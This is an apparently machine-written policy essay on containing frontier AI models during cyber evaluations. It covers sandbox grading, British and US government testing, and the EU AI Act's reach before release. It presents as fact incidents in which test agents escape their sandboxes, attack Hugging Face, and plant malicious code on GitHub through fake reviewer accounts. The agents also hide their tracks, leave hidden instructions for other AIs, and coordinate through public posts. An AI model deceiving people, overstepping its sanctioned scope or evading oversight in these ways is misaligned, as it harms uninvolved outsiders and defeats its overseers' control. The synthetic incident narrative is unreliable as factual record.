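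In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. If these evaluators work on the developer's own systems, the weights stay there and one company is responsible for both the model and the environment. This would close the gap that caused trouble for Anthropic and Irregular, but it would not make the environment safe, since the Hugging Face attack started in one that OpenAI ran itself. How much the pledges help containment depends on whether the evaluators can inspect the sandbox, see the alerts and stop a run. The agreed scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's safeguards. An embedded evaluator working under those terms could report very little about the test environment, even after learning a lot about the model.

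### Toolkits and scores

Buyers have few tools for comparing test environments. The most widely shared is AISI's sandboxing toolkit for Inspect. AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from breaking into the machine that hosts the sandbox, and network isolation controls what the model can contact. The toolkit can manage simple containers, full virtual machines, and larger environments that start and stop on demand.

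AISI leaves the choice of isolation to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each test. That seems right for a toolkit, but two evaluators can both use Inspect with very different isolation, so readers learn almost nothing about containment from seeing Inspect named in a report.

A project called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, tries to supply an actual grade. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes how it works. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

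- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit works only if the program inside cooperates.
- 2: software enforces it and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could change the settings.
- 3: the core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it is on.
- 4: the protected thing simply doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures granularity, or how fine the control is. The taxonomy also sets thresholds for particular threats. For example, a sandbox must score at least 2 for its files, network and credentials to count as protected against data theft. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program that users can run inside a sandbox to test the claims.

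### One environment, graded

Suppose an evaluator sets up a capture-the-flag task in one small virtual machine, which contains both the agent's workspace and the vulnerable program it has to attack. The machine has no network device. The harness stays outside with the key to the model's API and passes commands in. On the taxonomy's scale, the strength scores might look like this:

| Layer | The example environment | Strength |
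|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | A small virtual machine separates the agent from the host | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Host software caps memory and running time; the operator can change the caps | 2 |
| 3. Files | The host's files are absent from the machine | 4 |
| 4. Network | No network device | 4 |
| 5. Credentials | No real passwords or keys inside | 4 |
| 6. Control of actions | The agent may run any command | 0 |
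| 7. Logging | The harness records commands and outputs outside the machine | 2 |

Another grader might differ by a point on resource limits or logging. The environment easily passes the threshold for data theft. The zero is deliberate, since a cyber test has to let the agent attack something, and an attack inside a sealed machine does little damage. Adding up the scores would therefore be misleading. This environment totals 20 out of 28, and one with an open internet connection and better logging could come close to that.

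If the agent needs to install software, the evaluator might connect the machine to an internal package store and block everything else. The network score then falls to about 2, which still meets the threshold. OpenAI had essentially this setup in July, and the TechRadar author also gives its network boundary a 2. Agents got through it using a previously unknown flaw. A 2 shows that a certain kind of barrier exists, but it doesn't measure how long that barrier would last against a particular model.

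If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, as happened at Irregular, the true network score is 0, but a grader working from the design documents will still record a 4. This is a serious weakness because the taxonomy's own product scores come almost entirely from documentation. Running the project's test program at the start of every run would be far more informative than publishing the score.

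The taxonomy also lets users combine products and take the best score at each layer. This seems too generous for containment, where the score should reflect the weakest route because an agent needs only one way out. METR's manual, for example, describes a separate switch for web search, which runs on the model provider's servers. With that switch on, the sealed virtual machine above would keep its 4 even though the model could read the live internet.

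The TechRadar article points out two more gaps. No layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as a shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. The logging layer's score reflects whether records exist and resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. One could also add problems outside the sandbox's design, such as a fictional target with a real company's name or a task that no model can solve.

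His attempt to grade OpenAI's July environment from public information mostly failed, because OpenAI had not described the files or resource limits and had described the computing environment only as "highly isolated". He gave credentials a 0 or 1 because agents used stolen ones against Hugging Face. That inference looks weak, since the agents found those credentials on the public web after they had escaped, and no sandbox setting could have hidden them there.

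*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a better-known scale with five security levels. The levels rise with the skill and resources of the attackers a laboratory could keep out, from amateurs to the most capable states. As TechRadar notes, they grade protection against the theft of weights, not whether a sandbox would contain an agent.

RAND's approach would be worth copying, though, because it grades a defence by the opponent it can withstand, which is what a tester wants to know. The sandbox taxonomy grades by mechanism. But RAND's approach would have the same problem as the company frameworks, since the tester would have to choose a level before the test and would need the test's result to choose the right one.

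### Accreditation and standards

No organization appears to accredit AI test environments as secure enough for dangerous-capability tests. An accreditor needs a standard to inspect against, and in May 2026 RUSI found no shared international standard even for giving outsiders access to frontier models. California's registry of auditors would not cover the machines on which auditors run a model.

Several documents come close to this subject but don't address it directly. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, sets "minimum operating conditions". Charnock and colleagues cite its requirement that evaluators get enough technical access to assess a system, which concerns the quality of the test. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations. For sandbox configuration, NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to other sources,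 including a NIST document and METR's example protocol for testing agents. The Frontier Model Forum described how its member companies arrange third-party assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" in August 2025, a year before the first break-in that anyone had to explain.

OpenAI published its own guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, in May 2026. It recommends ways to design valid tests of frontier models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the guide as asking evaluators to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The summary does not mention isolation. All of this predates the July attack and reflects the concern people then had about tests, which was that they would give wrong answers.

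### Do model reports disclose the conditions of a test?

Developers usually publish test results in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. These reports vary widely and often omit basic details of method, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers developed STREAM, a standard for reporting results on benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Readers can use it to score a report.

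The checklist covers what threat a test addresses, how the evaluator built and graded it, which version of the model was tested, how the model and people performed, and how the developer interpreted the result. One item covers the safety protections active during the test, which is useful for containment because it shows when a developer was relying on the environment alone. The summary checklist has no item on network access, isolation, monitoring or incidents during testing.

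That is reasonable for tests in which a model answers questions about biology and has no tools. But McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cyber security would be fairly simple, and the omission would matter there. A cyber version could ask whether the environment had internet access, who verified this and when, and whether any run went outside its scope. Anthropic could answer the last question only after its review in July. If it had needed to answer that question in each model report, it would probably have found the April break-ins sooner.

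Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. This is a workable answer to developers who may object that publishing a description of a sandbox helps anyone trying to break it, including future models trained on the description. However, STREAM scores measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well with a full description of a badly isolated environment.

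### Biosafety levels and penetration testers

People who want grades for AI test environments often have in mind the four biosafety levels used in biology laboratories. Each level has its own requirements for equipment, building features and working practices, and the strictest is for the most dangerous pathogens. Inspectors can check the building before any work starts. A similar rule for AI could match the strength of containment to the type of test and require the top level for cyber tests of new models with reduced safeguards.

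The comparison fails partly because a laboratory picks its level mainly from what biologists already know about the organism and the planned procedure, whereas an AI developer often runs the test because it doesn't know what the model can do. AI agents can also look for faults in their containment and leave notes about them for later agents, which viruses can't do. OpenAI's agents did something much like this with the package store, so a barrier that held last month may not hold this month, even if nobody has changed it.

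Penetration testing is closer in subject to AI evaluation. Bodies such as CREST accredit testing firms, and individual testers can take exams. An accreditor could examine whether an AI evaluator checks its networks, keeps its records and rehearses a shutdown, so that each buyer does not have to.

But in a penetration test, the accredited people carry out the attack themselves, and they know that accessing a stranger's server could be a crime. In an AI test, the attacker is a model that may be a few days old, and the firm can vouch only for the environment around it. A penetration test's client also normally owns the target and has agreed to the attack, while the companies that Claude broke into had not agreed to anything. A certificate describes only a firm's usual practice. As SC Media's columnist says, a competent provider can still have a faulty shared configuration, and annual inspections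 would probably miss a connection that somebody left open between visits.

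## How government testing bodies contain the models they test

The British and US governments test frontier models in their own environments. Developers hand the models over voluntarily, and the government bodies then face the same containment problem as private evaluators such as Irregular. The UK's AISI had a serious failure in July 2026. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them used it to deceive real people.

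### The British arrangement

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express reports. It can turn off the developers' filters for its tests. It runs each model in its own environment to see what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI publishes some of its results, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

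AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would take legislation. Without that power, AISI presumably can't delay a model's release either, so its influence depends on persuasion and on what it publishes.

AISI's access became uncertain in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although similar US organisations had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had received the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

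On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI presumably got Astra only after the US review, but the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

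Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent weeks in talks with US officials and the developers to keep its access. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so the length of the gap is known only from press reports. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

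The dispute over access also affects containment. If AISI has to wait for US agencies to finish and the release date stays the same, it has fewer days with the model and less time to attack its own sandbox before testing the model. AISI also has little leverage to insist on containment rules, because companies can stop sending it models.

### The US arrangement

In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Cybersecurity Dive describes this as a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had scrapped AI security reviews it considered too burdensome. The administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. When the new evaluations were announced, it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use.

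A June 2026 executive order covers voluntary cyber testing. According to Semafor, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House says it talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cyber risks, but it doesn't plan to publish the details. Politico's sources expected the vetting to cover only US developers' top models and to exempt cheaper AI software.

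Safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, arguing that governments don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods and that outsiders can't judge a method they can't see. Semafor's columnist thinks there is little to hide yet because the science is so immature. He thinks the tests are really useful for giving the government early knowledge of coming developments, including in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He doesn't expect the tests to certify any model as safe.

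That is a fair reason to keep the results private, and probably the tasks, but a much weaker reason to withhold details of containment. The government could say whether its tests run offline, whether anyone watches them live and whom it would notify after a failure, without revealing what a model can do.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could treat its test environments as part of its internal controls and ask the auditor to examine them. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that left them out would face no legal penalty under it.

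### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. AISI carried out 122 runs in total, using seven models on the two ranges. Each agent had to complete a cyber security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems.

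AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Both were standard in its cyber tests.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
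|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, a far higher rate than Irregular reported for its own simulations. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the organisations counted different things on different tasks, but AISI's result shows that a low rate in one environment doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

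The most serious incident involved a Mythos 5 agent and lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It chose a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, researched its maintainers, and submitted a change containing malicious code.

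A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent used fake accounts to support it. It used one to claim that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and another to thank the first for its independent review. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that the agent calculated how many minutes to leave between posts to make them look independent. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, but the maintainer refused the code.

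The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It left hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

One agent in the test posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with any agent on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. AISI was running these agents separately, but they could pass information to each other through the open internet, much as agents at OpenAI had through the package store.

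### Harm and detection

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Herald Business reports that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories. If that count is right, nobody stopped the malware from running in those repositories, so the lack of harm depended partly on what it did there.

People who had not agreed to act as safeguards for a government test prevented worse outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases worse outcomes were only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

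AISI discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

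AISI's shutdown was much faster than OpenAI's on 19 July. But AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor. Ordinary traffic to GitHub would probably have looked normal in a test where agents were supposed to download tools, and the attack might have continued for longer.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing.

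### Why it happened

AISI traces the behaviour to the agents' persistence with a difficult task. In some runs, AISI had accidentally made the task harder with a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Impossible tasks had also led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes. But the faulty prompt explains only some of the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

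AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online. AISI's technical report lists this among five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need such instructions. An explicit ban on contacting real people would have been easy to add, although it might not have worked.

It is unclear how much the agents understood. Herald Business reports that Mythos 5 first considered whether the whole internet might be simulated, then decided that GitHub was probably real and that its own actions had real consequences, but carried on. AISI says it can't determine exactly when the agent realised it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

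Experts disagreed about what to blame. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that talk of agents going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more concerned about the agents themselves, because models from several developers keep taking routes their operators haven't authorised.

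Mitchell's explanation fits the supply-chain attack better than it fits the fake reviewers. AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, which is very different from deceiving a volunteer programmer. Her point about human decisions still holds, since AISI chose the connection, the level of monitoring and which filters to leave out. AISI (2026) later examined how alignment failures had contributed. It also wrote that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

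Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that people were lumping different failures together, although only AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. That is slightly too strong for OpenAI, which had alerts in June but didn't act on them decisively. It fits AISI, where nobody was watching the test as it ran. Checking for an open connection before each run would not have helped AISI, because its staff already knew the connection was open.

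### What AISI changed

With support from the NCSC, the AI Security Institute used its pause in high-risk cyber testing to make the three changes it had promised in August. It also worked on how it approves risk before restarting most of its testing around 1 October.

The pause had a cost, because AISI presumably had to test OpenAI's Astra without some of its most demanding cyber tests.

**Internet access.** AISI no longer gives agents internet access in cyber tests by default. Staff have to justify it each time, and AISI has tightened the controls on what agents can reach. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so in July the cyber tests, which were the most likely to produce an attack, had the weakest network limits.

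The July case shows how specific these controls need to be. An agent may have a good reason to download a tool from GitHub, but it could also post malicious code there. An allowlist that includes GitHub permits both. To allow only downloads, a gateway has to inspect the traffic and block logins, new accounts and posts. Even then, an agent could smuggle out small amounts of information in the web addresses it requests.

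**Live monitoring.** AISI's general security monitoring detected the July incident only after the agent had contacted real people. The new monitoring covers the evaluation itself and is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Blocking matters more than flagging because a message to a stranger takes effect as soon as it is sent. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough.

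**Test design.** AISI now wants to design its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks won't help when an agent could use the intended route but ignores it.

AISI says it has improved how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. This may be the most important change, because the July failure began with AISI's judgement that open internet access was acceptable for earlier generations of models, which it did not revisit quickly enough as models improved. If the approval had applied only to a named model and expired when a stronger one arrived, AISI would have had to review it before Mythos 5 went online.

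AISI calls the work so far a first phase, and it covers only "most" testing. In August, AISI was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. That audit could matter a good deal, because internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests and nobody had built monitoring for them.

### Realism against isolation

AISI gave the model internet access because testing without it could lead a government to underestimate the threat the model poses. For example, the simulated network might run a program with a security flaw that someone described online last month. A human attacker would search for the program's name, download a working attack and use it within minutes. A model in a sealed environment would have to rediscover the flaw by itself. If it failed, the evaluator might report that the model couldn't break into the network, when it would have done so easily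 with a search engine.

With the internet on, however, the agent can attack people who have nothing to do with the test. Several arrangements fall between these extremes:

| What the agent can reach | What the test may miss | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed network with tools installed beforehand | Attacks that need a tool or fact nobody supplied | Very low, if someone verifies the seal |
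| A sealed network with stored web pages, software and simulated people | Behaviour that depends on live websites or real people | Very low, with the same condition |
| Downloads from approved sites through a gateway | Attacks that need accounts, posts or messages | Moderate, because the gateway could have a flaw |
| The live internet, with automatic blocking and human approval for risky actions | Actions that the monitor or a person stops | Higher, because a monitor can miss something |
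| The live internet with general security monitoring, as at AISI in July | Least of the five | Highest |

The sealed network with stored copies seems the best starting point for most cyber tests. It provides much of what an attacker would look up, and OpenAI has chosen something similar for training its most advanced models. The evaluator has to guess what the agent will need, but if the agent looks for a missing tool, the transcript will show it, and the evaluator can add the tool and rerun the test.

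People are harder to simulate convincingly. A test could include a fake code-sharing site where another AI model plays the maintainer. If the agent invented supporters for its malicious code, the evaluator would learn much of what AISI learned in July without involving a real volunteer. But the agent might notice that the site was fake and behave differently.

More realistic simulations also give a model more reason to suspect that the real internet is simulated. Mythos 5 had convinced itself of this in Anthropic's earlier tests, and it considered the possibility at AISI. So although a convincing simulation makes a test more informative, it could make a later mistake with a live connection more dangerous.

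Live internet access is easier to defend if the evaluator uses it last. The evaluator could start offline, and if the model completes the whole attack there, going online would add little. If the model fails, the evaluator can supply what it lacked and repeat the test. The evaluator would open a connection only if an important question still depended on the live internet, and then only for a few closely watched runs. This takes time, which AISI may not have if it receives a model days before release.

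Open access doesn't always make a test more accurate, either. Agents that share accounts and instructions no longer give independent results, and the time an agent spends deceiving a maintainer shows little about which of two cyber ranges is harder. AISI did learn something important from the July runs, since it had never seen an agent target real people in this way. Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but added that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Those two comments seem hard to reconcile, because a test that exposes strangers to attack is reasonable practice only if someone is watching it.

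AISI also says the incident happened in a "controlled evaluation". The controls protected AISI's own systems, since no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack them, but did very little to protect the maintainers on GitHub.

### Whether either government sets binding rules

Neither arrangement appears to impose containment rules on developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to help industry develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The prime minister had committed in September to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The government also plans procedures for responding to incidents with AI agents, including how to contain them and support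 the people affected.

The US practices of October 2026, which CAISSI helped write, are voluntary. The 30-day request determines when a developer submits a model for government testing, but it doesn't cover how the developer contains the model during the months of internal tests before that.

AISI's own tests also appear to have no published, binding containment standard. AISI has promised specific changes, reported on its progress and kept its riskiest tests on hold until it had made them, which is more open than most companies were in 2026. Still, AISI decides for itself when a connection is justified and when its controls are good enough, and no outside body seems to have the power to stop it from running a test. In the US, the cyber testing framework has been kept private, so it is hard for outsiders to find out which containment rules apply or whether they are binding.

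AI companies may set the most specific conditions on government tests. Anthropic's August practices for outside testers presumably apply to AISI and CAISI. Anthropic can withhold a model from a tester that refuses to follow them, which gives it more leverage over AISI than AISI has over Anthropic. After the July incident, an Anthropic spokesperson called for "stronger, shared standards for how evaluation environments are built and secured".

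Martin was wary of rushing to legislate after each incident and thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures in testing. The Trump administration, however, has considered requiring government review of all new models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mandatory review would give testers the secure access that AISI lacks. It would also send many more models through government test environments, probably with some of their safeguards off, so the rules for those environments should be set before review becomes mandatory.

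## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models for serious risks, which neither Britain nor the US federal government does. The Act does not expressly require the test environment to contain the model. Lawyers can infer such a requirement from the Act's broader duties, but only if those duties apply before a model goes on the market, which is disputed.

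### Which models and which duties

The Act's heaviest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". According to the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

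The computing threshold avoids the order problem in company frameworks, because a developer can add up the computing before it runs a single test.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties, the first two of which appear in full in RGPD's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing"
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model
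- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The evaluation duty requires testing but doesn't specify where it should happen. The cybersecurity duty protects the model from outsiders rather than containing it. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists concerns such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft.

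The duty to mitigate risks from development is the best basis for a containment rule. An agent escaping during a test is a risk of development. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes both loss of control and cyber offence, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A provider that ran cyber tests without checking for an open connection would have trouble showing that it had mitigated that risk. The provider could reply that a break-in at one small company isn't systemic. The Commission would then have to argue that the systemic risk comes from running thousands of such tests.

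### What the Code asks of a test environment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter has ten commitments, divided into measures, and several appendices, but none of these is a dedicated rule on containing tests.

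| Provision | What a signatory promises | Bearing on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 | Rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations by qualified teams | Creates the need for containment; asks for appropriate security during evaluations |
| Appendix 3.5 | Independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Covers evaluators' information security, with no rule on isolating the agent |
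| Measure 4.2 | Continue development or use only if systemic risks are acceptable | Could stop an unsafe test or internal use, but sets no test for isolation |
| Commitment 5 | Appropriate safety mitigations throughout the lifecycle | Broad enough to include containment; the examples mostly concern model behaviour and user access |
| Commitment 6 and most of Appendix 4 | Protection against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" | Weight security only |
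| Appendix 4.4 | Protection against insider threats, including from models | Includes sandboxes, mainly to stop a model from copying out its own weights |
| Commitment 9 | Serious-incident reports by fixed deadlines | Applies after containment has failed |

Appendix 3 says that evaluation teams should have access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. This is the riskiest test condition, and signatories are told to consider the security risks of this access and take appropriate measures. A regulator could read those measures to include an offline sandbox, but a developer could just as easily read them as a rule against leaking the model.

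The same appendix gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation. That is several times what Irregular usually gets, though an evaluator could spend all of it testing the model without checking the sandbox.

Outside evaluators need suitable information-security procedures of their own. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Similar safety depends partly on benchmark scores. Two models with the same scores may behave quite differently when they get stuck, so the exemption is a poor guide to how much containment a test needs.

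Appendix 4.4 comes closest to addressing containment during dangerous-capability tests. It treats the model as a possible insider threat that might steal its own weights or sabotage the developer's work, and it includes sandboxes among the defences. But a sandbox that only guarded the weights would not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The chapter also states that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". Good practice elsewhere could therefore gradually become an expectation under the Code. Now that Anthropic verifies isolation before every evaluation and the US agencies recommend allowlists, a signatory that neither verifies isolation nor uses allowlists will find it harder to call its measures appropriate.

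Commitment 8 covers who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on 28 October, identifies four roles that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also covers the money, staff, information and computing that the people in these roles need. A person who owned the risk of an agent escaping could demand proof of isolation from an evaluator such as Irregular, but the commitment doesn't require a separate owner for each test.

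Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but three of the Code's measures do. Under these measures, a near miss can inform the search for new risks, lead to an update of the report on a model, or require the company to fully reassess its safety framework if the event suggests that risks are no longer acceptable. The takeover of OpenAI's package store on 4 July looks like a near miss of that kind. But the measures leave the signatory to judge what the event suggests, and do not clearly require it to stop testing in the meantime.

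### What signing changes

Signing the Code gives a provider an easier way to prove that it follows the law. Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as having a "presumption of conformity" and expects them to face less paperwork and legal uncertainty. That phrase probably overstates the Code's legal effect, since Article 55 grants the presumption for harmonised standards and only lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

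Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. If Meta still hasn't signed, it hasn't committed to the Code's deadlines, even though one of its models broke out of one of Irregular's tests. Meta would still have to meet the duties in Article 55 and explain to the Commission how it does so.

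The Commission presumably couldn't fine a signatory just for breaking a promise in the Code that goes further than the Act. What the Act itself covers is therefore important, especially for tests before release.

### Does the Act apply before release?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market under its own name, so a company still testing an unreleased model may not be that model's provider. On this reading, the Act did not cover OpenAI's research model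 in the Hugging Face attack.

The narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) best, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Article 55 covers risks from "development", and Recital 114 expects evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". If the exclusion removed every test before release, both passages would have little effect. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run and continuing through all later development, before or after release. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also defended the rules in October as covering the lifecycle of models.

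One way to reconcile the texts is to read them as making a company responsible, once it releases a model, for what it did before release. A provider that puts a model on the market must then be able to show that it assessed and mitigated risks during development. This seems the most sensible reading, but it leaves out models that never reach the market. It also creates an odd incentive, because a company that finds a model too dangerous to sell would escape duties that apply to safer ones.

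Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support, since it treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own product, and exempts internal use only if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's chatbot might therefore be covered. A model that is only run on cybersecurity tests would be harder to include, although one could argue that it affected people's rights once it had copied their data.

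A Commission official has suggested another route, telling Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. This is hard to find in Article 2(8), which excludes work from the Act based on its stage and makes no exception for its consequences.

The article makes an exception to this exclusion for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This describes a planned trial, such as trying out a recruitment tool on real applicants. A cyber test that was meant to stay in a simulation doesn't easily fit the definition, even if the agent ends up attacking a real company. Stretching the exception to cover such accidents would make the scope of the exclusion uncertain.

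These arguments aren't necessary for some of the July cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack on Hugging Face alongside the research model. Once a model is on the market, Article 2(8) no longer clearly exempts later tests of it. A future attack involving only an unreleased model would be a much harder case.

### A break-in without physical harm

Suppose a US developer that has signed the Code tests an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, in an environment mistakenly connected to the internet. The model breaks into a software company in Lyon and copies a database with details of several hundred customers. Nobody is hurt, and the company's service keeps running. The developer would go through the following steps to find out whether it must report this.

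1. It decides whether the Act covers the test. On the narrow reading, Article 55 doesn't apply and the analysis ends here. If duties depend on a later release, the developer may not yet know the answer, which makes a deadline of a few days almost unworkable. The safe choice is to assume that the Act applies.

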